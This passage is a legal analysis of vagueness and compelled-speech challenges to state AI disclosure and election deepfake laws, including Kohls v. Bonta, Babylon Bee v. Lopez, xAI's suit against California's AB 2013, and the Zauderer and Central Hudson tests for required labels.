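Some laws also give offenders a cure period, which is time to fix a violation before they face a penalty. Texas's AI governance act of 2025 gives companies 60 days after the attorney general notifies them. This largely solves the problem of notice, since a company learns how the state reads the law before it can be penalized. It does less to prevent arbitrary enforcement, because the attorney general still chooses whom to notify. A cure period also works better for a permanent notice in a chat window than for a campaign advertisement, which may influence the vote before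 the 60 days are up.

### Training data: "dataset" was probably clear enough

In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal court for central California found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win its vagueness claim against AB 2013, the state's training-data law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reproduces the opinion at length.

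The law calls for a "high-level summary" of training data and lists twelve topics the summary must cover. Bernal acknowledged that the phrase might not be clear on its own but found that the list made up for this. xAI also objected that the law did not define "dataset" or "data point". Bernal answered that the company had used "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint and had not alleged that the term was ambiguous by industry standards.

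xAI's better objection was that the list is not exhaustive, so a developer can cover all twelve topics and still not know whether it has complied. Bernal relied on Ninth Circuit precedent that a legal standard can be clear even without a list of factors, and reasoned that an incomplete list should then be sufficient too. The comparison is not entirely convincing. Factors help someone apply a standard, but AB 2013's topics are the contents of a required document, and a developer who must include more than the twelve needs to know what else to write. In practice the risk is probably small, because a regulator would have trouble penalizing a company that had covered every listed topic in good faith.

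Bernal left other questions open. The statute refers in some places to data used to "train" a system and in others to data used in its "development", and deciding whether these differ would require evidence about legislative intent and industry usage. xAI also asked whether it had to make disclosures for systems it licensed from others. Bernal did not answer because xAI had brought only an as-applied challenge and had not alleged that it licensed any. A developer that does license systems could still raise the question.

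### Election media: a law about risk was void

Five weeks earlier, on January 30, 2026, the federal court in Hawaii had ruled the other way on Act 191. In *Babylon Bee v. Lopez*, it held that the act violated the First Amendment and was also void for vagueness under the Fourteenth.

The court focused on the act's central prohibition, which applied to anyone who spread deceptive election media in "reckless disregard of the risk of harming" a candidate's reputation or chances of winning, or of changing how people vote. The court found that speakers had to judge this risk themselves, without objective criteria. Officials had to judge it too, and because the act did not require actual harm, they could rely only on their own "value judgments and biases". The court concluded that officials might target views they disliked, and that people would stay silent as a result.

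The court rejected Hawaii's argument that the recklessness requirement narrowed the act. It found that the requirement instead made the prohibition harder to understand, since a speaker had to be reckless about something that nobody could measure. The court also counted other vague terms against the act, including "digital technology", which the act did not define, although it defined artificial intelligence. At the hearing, the state's lawyer conceded that the act could apply to a private message to a single person.

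The Supreme Court has been more willing to accept risk as a legal standard. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), it struck down a sentencing provision on crimes that pose a "serious potential risk" of injury, because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and estimate how dangerous it was. But it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard like "substantial risk" to what someone actually did. Recklessness is also an ordinary basis for criminal liability. So the Hawaii ruling would be weak if it depended only on the word "risk".

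The vagueness objection is stronger when it concerns what was at risk, because people disagree about what harms a candidate's prospects, whereas everyone agrees that a broken leg is a harm. The problem with the clause about changing how people vote is more its breadth than its lack of clarity. Nearly every political message is meant to change how people vote, so officials can pick their targets from almost all messages that meet the act's other conditions.

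The state did not appeal, and it paid more than $118,000 in attorneys' fees in a settlement, according to Alliance Defending Freedom, which represented the plaintiffs. The decision is final for Hawaii, but other courts don't have to follow it.

The two rulings are compatible. The words in AB 2013 describe a developer's own files, which its engineers can examine, but complying with Act 191 required predicting how strangers would react. Act 191 also allowed criminal prosecution over political speech, whereas AB 2013 regulates companies selling a product. Bernal's ruling was only preliminary, and he noted that evidence might later change the result.

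### The California and Montana election cases

Before the Hawaii ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California had also found an election deepfake law vague. Its *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) in *Kohls v. Bonta* decided both the vagueness and speech claims against California's AB 2839. The act covered content "reasonably likely to harm the reputation or electoral prospects of a candidate", or likely to undermine confidence in an election's outcome. The judge found these standards too subjective and gave the example of a fake video in which a candidate calls for open borders. It might please the candidate's base and offend other voters, so whether it does harm depends on who sees it.

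The judge also relied on an exchange at oral argument. The lawsuit began over a parody video of Kamala Harris, and the state's lawyer took no position on whether the act covered it. The judge accepted that there will always be marginal cases, but considered it a bad sign that the state couldn't classify the video that started the case.

This part of the opinion is hard to reconcile with an earlier part, where the judge wrote that the plaintiffs' parody advertisements, including ones about Harris, "would violate AB 2839". If they clearly violated the law, the rule from *Holder* should have barred the plaintiffs from arguing that it was vague as applied to others. The two passages are consistent only if the doubt was about the harm clause, because in the earlier one the judge discussed whether the videos looked authentic but not whether they were likely to harm anyone.

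In Montana, the plaintiffs also claimed vagueness, but Judge Susan Watters appears to have granted the preliminary injunction of September 16, 2026 on free speech grounds alone. AI Challenge Watch lists vagueness among the claims but reports only free speech grounds for the injunction. *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) and MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) also describe it as a First Amendment ruling. Courts often stop once one claim justifies an injunction, so we can infer little from the ruling about whether the vagueness claim was strong.

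### How secure the common phrases are

Lawyers constantly use phrases of degree such as "substantially altered", but these phrases become a problem when they have no settled meaning in their context. In *Gentile v. State Bar of Nevada* (1991), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let lawyers describe the "general" nature of a client's defense to the press "without elaboration", because neither term had an established meaning there. "Substantially altered" has no established meaning for photographs either.

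The phrase is least vulnerable to a vagueness challenge in a law like Washington's, which lists exclusions and applies to large companies with engineers and lawyers. It is more vulnerable in California's rule for political advertisements, though the rule's civil penalties and exclusion for immaterial changes help. New York's FAIR News Act would be the easiest to challenge, since it applies a similar phrase to the press without a definition or a knowledge requirement. Its small civil fines would help, but probably not enough to outweigh the strict treatment of laws that affect news reporting.

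The "reasonable person" standard has a much longer history. Juries use it to decide whether a driver was careless or an advertisement misleading. Monforton and Schulman argue that it is not enough for political speech, because reasonable people differ about what looks realistic. They note that the legislators who complained about the Montana flyers were presumably reasonable people. They also cite *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that a state could not convict someone of making threats merely because a reasonable person would find the words threatening. But that case was about how much fault a speaker must have, so it supports adding a knowledge requirement more than it supports calling the standard vague.

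How well the phrase withstands a vagueness challenge depends on what the reasonable person has to decide. A survey of viewers could help show whether a video looks real. Montana's comparison with an original is harder to make, as the earlier courthouse background example showed. Predicting how a video will affect an election is hardest, and even professional campaign consultants get it wrong.

"Materially deceptive" means little on its own, so whether a law is too vague depends on how it defines the term. In both California and Hawaii, the vagueness rulings focused on the clauses about harm to candidates and elections, not on whether the media would pass for real. Deleting the harm clause would make a law clearer, but the law would then also cover harmless realistic fakes, such as an invented clip of a candidate petting a dog, and the state would find it harder to explain why each of them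 needs a label.

"Clear and conspicuous" is probably the most secure of these phrases. Consumer and commercial law have used it for decades, and it roughly means that an ordinary customer would notice and understand the statement. Its meaning is less certain in newer formats, such as a voice assistant or a six-second clip, where there are fewer court decisions to consult. Legislatures can remove the doubt by prescribing a type size, but the judge in *Kohls* found that AB 2839's size rule would often make the disclaimer fill the whole screen.

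The phrase "high-level summary" has survived one early challenge because a list of twelve topics follows it. A state that used the phrase without such a list could not count on the same result.

### Does an unclear edge make a law void?

Some critics of disclosure laws argue more generally that no definition of AI use can be precise, because software assistance ranges continuously from correcting spelling to generating a whole film. Any line across that range, they say, is arbitrary and will soon be out of date. If this argument were enough to void a law, no state could require any AI label.

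Legislatures can write a precise definition, but they have trouble writing one that also covers everything they care about. For example, a law could cover only images that a program generated entirely from a written prompt, and publishers would know in nearly every case whether it applied. But that law would not cover a real photograph edited to add an envelope of cash.

The argument would also make negligence, fraud and fair use in copyright too vague to enforce, since they all depend on matters of degree. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Supreme Court explained that a law is vague when nobody can say what fact it depends on, not when that fact is sometimes hard to prove. A law that depends on whether a generator produced an image specifies a fact, even if the evidence has disappeared, but one that depends on whether AI helped "significantly" may not, unless it explains how to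 measure help.

Defenders of disclosure laws argue that a law can be unclear at the edges if its core is clear. *Grayned* and *Hoffman Estates* support them, as does the rule that challengers can't rely on a law being unclear as applied to others. But the Supreme Court rejected the strongest version of this argument in *Johnson*, where it struck down a sentencing provision even though some crimes obviously posed a serious risk of injury. The Court wrote that a few clear cases don't save a provision that is otherwise hopelessly unclear. Judges still disagree about how far that reasoning extends beyond criminal sentencing.

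A clear core of covered cases therefore helps a law survive but doesn't guarantee that it will. For speech laws, much depends on what cautious people do when they are unsure whether the law applies. They stay silent under a ban, but under a simple label law they can speak and add a label that they may not need. This usually harms them less than staying silent, though an unnecessary "AI" label on a carefully reported article could damage the reporter's reputation. The share of cases in doubt matters too. When almost all pictures were either wholly generated or untouched by AI, a word like "substantially" left few cases in doubt. In a newsroom where reporters use AI to transcribe, translate, summarize and edit, doubtful cases could make up most of the day's work, and a judge would have much better grounds for finding the same word too vague.

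## Which constitutional test does a required disclosure face?

A disclosure law that is clear enough to follow must still survive whichever of the four compelled speech tests applies to it. Judges choose the test by working through a series of questions, in roughly this order:

1. Does the law compel speech? If it regulates only conduct, the First Amendment claim usually ends here.
2. Is the speech commercial? If not, strict scrutiny usually applies.
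3. Is the required statement purely factual and uncontroversial? If so, and if it is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome, the law passes *Zauderer* review.
4. If the speech is commercial but *Zauderer* review does not apply, does the law satisfy the *Central Hudson* test?

Disclaimers on campaign advertisements are the main exception, since courts may review them under exacting scrutiny instead.

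The Supreme Court has never set out this list in a single opinion. Lower courts assembled it from cases about flag salutes, electricity advertisements and lawyers' fees. Whether most AI label requirements survive a constitutional challenge depends on questions that still divide those courts: how far commercial speech extends beyond advertising, whether *Zauderer* review covers laws that don't aim to prevent deception, and what makes a fact controversial.

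### Does the law compel speech?

The right not to speak goes back to *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943). West Virginia schools had expelled Jehovah's Witness children who refused to salute the flag and recite the Pledge of Allegiance. The Supreme Court ruled for the children, and Justice Jackson wrote that "no official, high or petty, can prescribe what shall be orthodox" in matters of opinion.

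In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), the Court extended this principle to messages that people merely carry around. New Hampshire had jailed George Maynard after he covered the motto "Live Free or Die" on his license plate. The majority held that the state could not make him display its message on his own car, even though, as a dissenting justice pointed out, he could have added a bumper sticker disagreeing with the motto.

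Both cases involved beliefs, whereas an AI label usually states a fact. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Court held that this distinction does not matter when the speech is fully protected. North Carolina required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what percentage of the money they had recently raised went to charity. The Court struck the rule down, even though the figures were true and donors might well have wanted them. It reasoned that a state could otherwise make anyone who supports a public project begin each speech with the average cost overruns of similar projects.

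The Court added that North Carolina could publish the figures itself, and that it could narrowly require fundraisers to disclose that they were professionals. Defenders of short AI labels can cite the second point, because "I am a paid fundraiser" is about as brief and neutral as "a program made this". But the Court was discussing people who ask strangers for money, which most people who publish pictures don't do.

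These cases don't apply to a law that regulates conduct and requires speech only as a by-product. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), law schools objected to a federal law that cut funding to universities unless they gave military recruiters the same access as other employers. Equal access could include emailing students about a recruiter's visit, and the Court found such emails incidental to the rule about access. A law requiring a visible AI label can't qualify, because its whole purpose is to require that statement.

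A latent disclosure has a better chance. A state can compare it to an engine's serial number, which is part of how a manufacturer must build the product. Challengers can answer that the hidden record states who made a file and when, and exists so that software can show people this information. Their answer is stronger if the same law also requires platforms to show users the record, as California's will from January 2027.

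### How far does commercial speech extend?

*Riley* protects speakers from compelled disclosure even of facts when their speech is not commercial, so a state defending a label usually begins by arguing that the speech is commercial. In *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), the Supreme Court described commercial speech as expression "related solely to the economic interests of the speaker and its audience". In other cases, it has described commercial speech more narrowly, as speech that "does no more than propose a commercial transaction".

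Ordinary advertising fits both descriptions. For mixed material, courts use three factors from *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), a case about a condom maker's pamphlets on sexually transmitted disease. They ask whether the material is an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product and whether the speaker has an economic motive. A profit motive alone doesn't make speech commercial, since the First Amendment fully protects newspapers and films even though they are sold for profit.

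Many AI disclosures are reports in which a company describes its own business, such as a summary of training data on a website, rather than advertising or art. The closest precedents involve social media. California's AB 587 of 2022 required large platforms to report to the state attorney general twice a year on whether their terms of service defined hate speech or racism, extremism, misinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. They also had to provide any definitions and describe how they enforced those terms.

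X Corp., which owns the former Twitter, sued. A district judge applied *Zauderer* review and refused to block the law, but the Ninth Circuit reversed in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). It held that the reports were not commercial speech because they did more than describe a product to its users. The law required each company to address the intensely disputed question of what counts as hate speech or misinformation. The panel therefore applied strict scrutiny. Sokhansanj and Arnold point out that the panel suggested a state could still require platforms to publish their terms of service and existing moderation policies. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the disputed provisions.

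By then, New York had enacted a similar law, the Stop Hiding Hate Act. X sued again, arguing that New York had copied the provisions the Ninth Circuit had blocked. In August 2026, a federal judge held that the law does not violate the First Amendment and threw out the challenge, according to Law360's *X Loses Challenge To NY Social Media Disclosure Law*.

The two statutes require nearly the same information, so the different results come from how judges understood the requirement, not from its wording. Both laws require a company to say whether it defines hate speech and, if so, how. A judge can treat this as a request for a fact about an existing document, which the company answers by copying out its terms or writing "no", much as it would under the simpler law that the Ninth Circuit said it might accept. The Ninth Circuit instead treated it as pressure to take a public position on a subject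 where any answer will anger someone.

The two cases were also decided under different precedent. Federal judges in New York follow the Second Circuit, which has reviewed business disclosures leniently since at least 2001, when it upheld Vermont's labeling requirement for lamps containing mercury. The New York decision is only a trial judge's ruling, and X can appeal. The Ninth Circuit's decision binds federal courts in nine western states. California, Washington, Montana and Hawaii are among them, and all four have passed AI disclosure laws.

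The Ninth Circuit returned to the subject on November 9, 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a challenge to two California climate laws. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to publish their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish reports on their financial risks from climate change. The court estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

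According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261* (2025), the business groups that sued argued that both laws compel "ideological" and "judgment-laden" speech. The Ninth Circuit agreed in part, but held that reporting emissions from a company's own operations (Scope 1) and from the energy it buys (Scope 2) is commercial speech. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the majority's comparison of these figures to "product warnings in capital markets", since high emissions may be a warning to investors of lower returns.

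Scope 3 covers emissions by suppliers, customers and others whom the company doesn't control. The majority found these emissions too loosely connected to the company's own operations and transactions for their disclosure to count as commercial speech. The panel unanimously found SB 261 likely unconstitutional for a different reason. The law requires companies to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputation, and to judge how climate change should affect their plans, as Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains. Judge Mark Bennett would also have blocked all of SB 253, according to Stempel's *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (2026).

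*Sanchez* is a ruling on a preliminary injunction, and the full Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court could still review it. For now it helps states in one respect, because the court called emissions reports commercial speech even though they are not advertisements. It also suggests that this category has limits, so a state can more easily make a company report facts about its own operations than about other people's, and will struggle to make it publish forecasts and value judgments. A rule that advertisers disclose their own use of an image generator resembles Scope 1 reporting, while a rule that a platform estimate how much of its users' content is AI-made is closer to Scope 3.

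### Must the state be preventing deception?

*Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) concerned an Ohio lawyer who advertised to women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. The advertisement promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could not punish the lawyer for including a drawing of the device, but could require him to mention the court costs. It reasoned that advertisers have only a "minimal" constitutional interest in leaving out facts about their own services. A disclosure rule is therefore valid if it is reasonably related to preventing deception and doesn't burden the advertiser too much.

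In *Milavetz v. United States* (2010), the Court applied the same test to a federal law that required firms advertising debt relief to state that they help people file for bankruptcy. A law firm objected that the government had no evidence that its advertisements misled anyone. The Court answered that the government didn't need any, because an offer to erase debts that doesn't mention bankruptcy is plainly likely to mislead. The law also let the firm use a statement similar to the suggested one, so the government was not dictating every word.

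Some AI labels also aim to prevent deception. A hotel that advertises an AI-generated picture of a pool it doesn't have misleads customers in much the same way as the debt relief firms did. But legislators also want labels to protect human performers, satisfy curiosity or help people trust genuine pictures, and it is less clear whether *Zauderer* review covers those aims.

The leading case for a broad reading of *Zauderer* is *American Meat Institute v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (2014). Meat companies objected to labels that named the countries where an animal was born, raised and slaughtered. Although the government did not defend the labels as a way to prevent deception, the full D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, applied *Zauderer* review and upheld them. It reasoned that a business has little interest in withholding facts about its product, whatever the government's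 aim. The court still required a real government interest, and found one in the long history of origin labels, shoppers' wish to choose American meat, and the labels' usefulness if meat made people ill. Two judges dissented.

Opponents reply that the Supreme Court has applied the lenient test only to misleading advertising. They can also point out that *Zauderer* mentions no interest except preventing deception. And since nobody has a right to mislead customers, they can argue that correcting a misleading advertisement takes little away from the advertiser, while adding facts to an honest one limits what the advertiser wanted to say. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe this narrower reading as a minority position. Although only the Supreme Court can settle the question, the broader reading fits its reasoning better, because an advertiser's "minimal" interest in staying silent about plain facts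 is no greater when the advertisement is honest.

The Ninth Circuit adopted the broader reading in *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), which concerned a notice about radiation from mobile phones, but judges in that circuit have become reluctant to rely on it. Judge Bernal reviewed California's training-data law under *Central Hudson* because the law was so far from *Zauderer*'s original setting. The *Sanchez* majority upheld the emissions reports under intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether *Zauderer* applied. A judge has little reason to decide whether *Zauderer*'s easier test applies if a law can pass intermediate scrutiny, so states that prepare to defend their laws only under *Zauderer* take a considerable risk.

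### When is a fact controversial?

The requirement that a statement be "uncontroversial" received little attention until *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had ordered licensed clinics that discourage abortion to post a notice stating that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion, and giving a phone number. Although the notice was accurate, the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* review because the notice described the state's services instead of the clinics' own, and because it concerned abortion, "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

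The Court did not explain whether either reason would have been enough alone. If the second is enough, a company could escape lenient review of a true statement about its own product merely because the public argues about the subject. Yet the Court also wrote that it was not questioning "health and safety warnings long considered permissible". A rule based only on the subject would threaten many of those warnings, and even the meat labels, since Americans argue about trade.

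Lower courts have since treated statements as controversial when people dispute whether they are true, and also when they draw the speaker into a political or moral quarrel. The phone notice in *CTIA* told buyers that carrying a phone in a pocket could exceed federal exposure guidelines. The Ninth Circuit upheld it because this was accurate, even though scientists disagreed about the danger, and because it did not make shops "take sides in a heated political controversy". (A district judge later set the ordinance aside because it conflicted with federal telecommunications rules.)

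The same court was less willing to allow one of California's cancer warnings. California's Proposition 65 requires warnings about chemicals "known to the state" to cause cancer. One is acrylamide, which forms when people fry potatoes or roast coffee beans. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit kept in place an order blocking new lawsuits to enforce the acrylamide warnings on food. Scientists disagree about whether acrylamide in food causes cancer in people, and the court thought ordinary shoppers would take "known" to mean the matter was settled.

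A year later, a divided panel rejected California's warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate. An international agency had classified it as probably carcinogenic, while the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency and other regulators had concluded it was unlikely to cause cancer. California offered a version of the warning that reported both opinions. Although every sentence in that version was true, the majority found that it conveyed the message that glyphosate is unsafe, which most regulators denied. The warning failed both *Zauderer* review and the *Central Hudson* test.

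Courts have moved in the other direction on cigarette warnings. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit struck down pictures that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted on cigarette packs, including one of a man exhaling smoke through a hole in his throat, finding that they aimed more to shock people than to inform them. The FDA tried again with new pictures and more specific text, and the Fifth Circuit upheld these under *Zauderer* in *RJ Reynolds v. FDA* (2024). It held that a picture can stir emotion and still be factual. The court considered a fact controversial if its truth is unsettled or its subject is a live and contentious political issue. The tobacco companies lost because hardly anyone still disputes that smoking causes the diseases shown.

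The next warnings to reach the courts are about social media. Starting January 1, 2027, California's AB 56 requires platforms to show young users a warning that social media is associated with significant mental health harms and "has not been proven safe for young users". The law attributes the warning to the Surgeon General, the federal government's chief public health spokesperson. NetChoice sued to block the law in October 2026 (Bilyk 2026, *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’*), arguing that the state is forcing services to "act as a mouthpiece" for the government (Law360, *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*). Calvert (2026) contends in *The Right Not to Speak*, published by the conservative think tank American Enterprise Institute, that the warnings are subjective and that such laws likely violate the First Amendment.

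California can correctly reply that the label only reports what the Surgeon General said. The glyphosate ruling makes that defense difficult, because that warning also attributed its claim to an official body. The state has a better argument if it can show that the harm is well established. Researchers agree that some teenagers suffer badly on social media, but they disagree about how much of the average decline in young people's mental health social media caused. On that evidence, the label is closer to the glyphosate warning than to the cigarette warning, although "associated with" is more careful than "causes".

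Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* notes that NetChoice, in challenging New York's law, cited a federal court's decision to block a similar law in Colorado. Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, announced the New York suit on November 13 and called the required text "state-scripted".

Most AI labels make no claim about danger, so a recent New Mexico case is a closer comparison than these cases. The state wanted manufacturers to label any product intentionally made with PFAS, the long-lasting compounds often called "forever chemicals". A federal judge temporarily blocked the requirement, finding that its opponents likely had a valid First Amendment claim, according to Law360's *Judge Finds NM PFAS Label Likely Violates First Amendment*. Like an AI label, a PFAS label discloses what went into a product. Challengers can argue that the state would not single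 out one ingredient unless it wanted buyers to avoid it, so the label implies a warning even if it contains none.

That argument works better for PFAS, which many people already associate with disease, than for AI. Some viewers take "made with AI" to mean low-quality, fake or stolen from artists, but others don't care, and a few are impressed. More neutral wording makes it harder to show that the state has taken a side.

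### How much space may a label take?

A factual and uncontroversial disclosure can still fail under *Zauderer*, because it must also be justified and not unduly burdensome. In *NIFLA*, California also required unlicensed pregnancy centers to include a notice in their advertisements saying that they had no medical license. The Supreme Court observed that a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have to surround those two words with a 29-word government statement in as many as 13 languages. California had shown only a hypothetical need for the notice, so the notice was invalid whether or not it was controversial.

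In *American Beverage Association v. San Francisco* (2019), a larger panel of Ninth Circuit judges blocked a city requirement that a warning about obesity, diabetes and tooth decay fill 20 percent of certain advertisements for sugary drinks. The record showed that a warning half that size would serve the city's purpose, so the majority did not need to decide whether the warning was factual.

The cigarette warnings that the Fifth Circuit approved are much bigger, covering the top half of the front and back of each pack and a fifth of each advertisement. The evidence helps reconcile the two rulings. The FDA could show that smokers had stopped noticing the small text warnings on packs, whereas San Francisco's evidence supported a smaller label than the one it chose. These cases don't set a fixed percentage, but a state that picks a size without testing a smaller one risks the same result as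 San Francisco.

AB 56 will be a hard case on this point too. The message it requires must cover at least a quarter of the screen when a young user first opens the app each day. After three hours of use, the message must fill at least three quarters of the screen for 30 seconds, and the user can't dismiss it. A small "AI" in the corner of an advertisement is trivial by comparison. A disclosure's length matters more in formats with little room. A sentence that fits easily below a magazine photograph could take up half of a six-second audio spot.

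### What must a state prove if *Zauderer* does not apply?

A required disclosure in commercial speech that fails *Zauderer* can still survive if it meets the *Central Hudson* test. In *Central Hudson*, New York had banned an electric utility from advertising to promote electricity use. The Supreme Court agreed that saving energy was a substantial interest and that the ban directly advanced it. But the ban also covered advertisements for devices that would save energy, so the Court found it more extensive than necessary. The Court later explained in *Board of Trustees v. Fox* (1989) that "necessary" requires a reasonable fit between the rule and its purpose, not the least restrictive rule possible.

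The main practical difference from *Zauderer* is that the state needs better evidence. In *Sanchez*, for example, California defended its Scope 1 and Scope 2 reports as a way to inform investors, reduce emissions and prevent misleading claims by companies. The majority accepted the first two interests and credited studies in which mandatory reporting had cut emissions by about 7 to 8 percent. It rejected the third because the record did not show that companies that discuss climate change routinely mislead people. California needed only one well-supported interest, so the two that the majority accepted were enough.

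The court applied strict scrutiny to the Scope 3 emissions requirement and reached a different result. To report these emissions, a company must collect data from its suppliers or rely on industry averages. The court found that neither method would produce data accurate enough to justify the burden, and that the reports had too weak a connection to investors' decisions. California had also offered no evidence that Scope 3 reports reduce emissions.

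Judges are also more demanding about alternatives under strict scrutiny. The challengers argued that California could estimate Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions itself, but the majority was not persuaded, because intermediate scrutiny leaves a legislature some choice of method. For Scope 3, where strict scrutiny applied, the possibility of state estimates counted against the law. Since a state can nearly always publish something itself, a challenger nearly always has an alternative to propose under strict scrutiny.

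The ruling has left even the successful part of SB 253 at risk, because the district court must now decide whether that part can survive without Scope 3. If it can't, companies may no longer have to report any emissions. A legislature that puts a modest AI disclosure and an ambitious one in the same act could have the same problem, unless it makes clear that each can operate alone.

### One label on two pictures

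Suppose a state requires the words "This image was made with AI", in small type, on every picture that a program generated entirely from a written prompt. A hotel publishes an advertisement with a generated picture of guests beside a pool, and a cartoonist publishes a generated drawing of the governor as an ostrich. The law clearly defines which pictures it covers, so neither the hotel nor the cartoonist has much of a vagueness claim.

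The law compels speech because the hotel must say something it would rather leave out. That speech is commercial on any definition, because the advertisement invites people to book a room. The statement is factual, since the hotel knows how it made the picture. Nobody disputes that fact, and the label expresses no opinion in the wider argument about AI. Those two points answer the objection a lawyer for the hotel could raise, that the statement is controversial because Americans argue about AI and the label makes guests suspicious. The burden is also light, since the label is one line of small type.

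The remaining doubt is about the state's purpose. If the picture shows a pool that doesn't exist, the label helps correct a false impression, and the law should pass even on the narrowest reading of *Zauderer*. If the hotel generated an accurate picture of its real pool to avoid paying a photographer, there is no false impression to correct, so the state has to rely on *American Meat Institute* and show some other substantial interest, or defend the law under *Central Hudson* with evidence that customers want the information and use it. The state would probably win in most courts. A federal judge in New York has already upheld a comparable label for prices set by algorithms.

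The second question has a different answer for the political cartoon, which isn't commercial speech because it proposes no transaction. That doesn't change when a newspaper pays for the cartoon and sells copies. Neither *Zauderer* review nor the *Central Hudson* test therefore applies. The label is still true, but its truth is irrelevant under *Riley*, and the law is content-based because it dictates words. The law must satisfy strict scrutiny unless the cartoon appears in a campaign's own advertisement, where the state could argue for exacting scrutiny.

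The state would probably fail that test. Preventing deception may be a compelling interest, but a cartoon of the governor as an ostrich will not deceive readers. If the state wants people to know how much commentary is AI-generated, it can pay for a study, encourage newspapers to label voluntarily or run its own advertisements. A law limited to pictures that people might mistake for photographs would be easier to defend, but it would not require a label on the cartoon.

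## Why have courts blocked labels on political deepfakes?

Between October 2024 and September 2026, federal judges ruled against election laws aimed at realistic fakes in California, Hawaii and Montana. Each law banned certain deceptive media around elections but let some or all speakers avoid the ban by adding a disclaimer. Because none of them simply required a label, the rulings are better evidence of how courts treat bans than of how they treat labels, and it is still uncertain whether a plain label rule for campaign advertisements would survive.

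### California: a disclaimer that filled the screen

On July 26, 2024, Christopher Kohls, who posts as "Mr. Reagan", published a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad in which an altered version of Harris's voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared it the same day, and his post drew over 100 million views. Governor Gavin Newsom responded that manipulating a voice in this way should be illegal, and on September 17 he signed AB 2839. Kohls sued that day. Fifteen days later, Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked nearly all of the law in his *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024).

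AB 2839 applied from 120 days before any California election. It prohibited people from knowingly and maliciously distributing materially deceptive content that showed a candidate doing or saying something they never did or said, if the content was reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. Other provisions protected election officials, elected officials and voting equipment. Satirists and candidates who made fakes of themselves could publish such content with a label, but a label did not make a serious fake of an opponent legal.

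In August 2025 Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California gave final judgment to Kohls and two other plaintiffs, including the satire site The Babylon Bee. He found that AB 2839 discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker. It was content-based because it applied only to certain election subjects. It was viewpoint-based because it punished fakes that harmed a candidate but not fakes that helped. A fake video of a candidate pulling a child out of a river would be legal, but one of the same candidate pushing the child in would not. The law discriminated by speaker because candidates and broadcasters could use a disclaimer while ordinary people faced a ban. The state accepted that strict scrutiny applied to the ban.

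California mainly argued that AB 2839 punished only knowing lies that cause harm, much as defamation and fraud laws do. Mendez answered that fraud requires a victim who relied on the lie, and that defamation law compensates people for concrete harm to their reputations. AB 2839 required only a likelihood of harm, including harm to something as indefinite as "electoral prospects". He also cited *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), where the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, to show that a deliberate lie does not lose protection just because it is a lie.

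His 2024 order had relied on a weaker argument, that *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) protects even deliberate lies about the government. But *Sullivan* also lets public officials win damages for defamatory statements that the speaker knew were false, so it gives limited support for blocking a law about lies that harm individual candidates.

Mendez thought the law differed most from defamation law in who could sue. Any recipient of the content could seek an injunction, damages and attorney's fees, even from someone who had only reposted it. A candidate's supporters could therefore sue a critic over a video even if the candidate chose to ignore it.

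The judge accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections. The state had pointed to robocalls in President Biden's voice that urged people not to vote in New Hampshire's 2024 primary. The state lost because its law was not the least restrictive means of serving that interest. Laws on defamation, privacy and copyright already gave some victims a remedy. The legislature could also have limited the law to lies about when and how to vote, or allowed only candidates who were actually harmed to sue.

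The two sides' experts disagreed about whether corrections work. California's expert said deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for governments to counter. The plaintiffs' expert said Community Notes, the crowd-written corrections on X, already work on a large scale. Mendez ruled for the plaintiffs on this point because the state had to prove that the alternatives would fail and had not shown that it had explored any.

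That reasoning is least convincing for a fake that appears the night before a vote. The 2024 order quotes Justice Louis Brandeis's advice that the remedy for falsehood is more speech, but his sentence begins "If there be time". A defamation suit would take even longer than a correction. However, AB 2839 applied for four months before every election, not only in such emergencies.

The satire label had to stay on screen throughout a video and state that the video had been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody, in letters at least as large as any other text on screen. On Kohls's video, the label would have covered the whole frame. In 2024, Mendez separately held that the label was compelled speech and that its size would make it fail even under exacting scrutiny or the lenient test for commercial disclosures.

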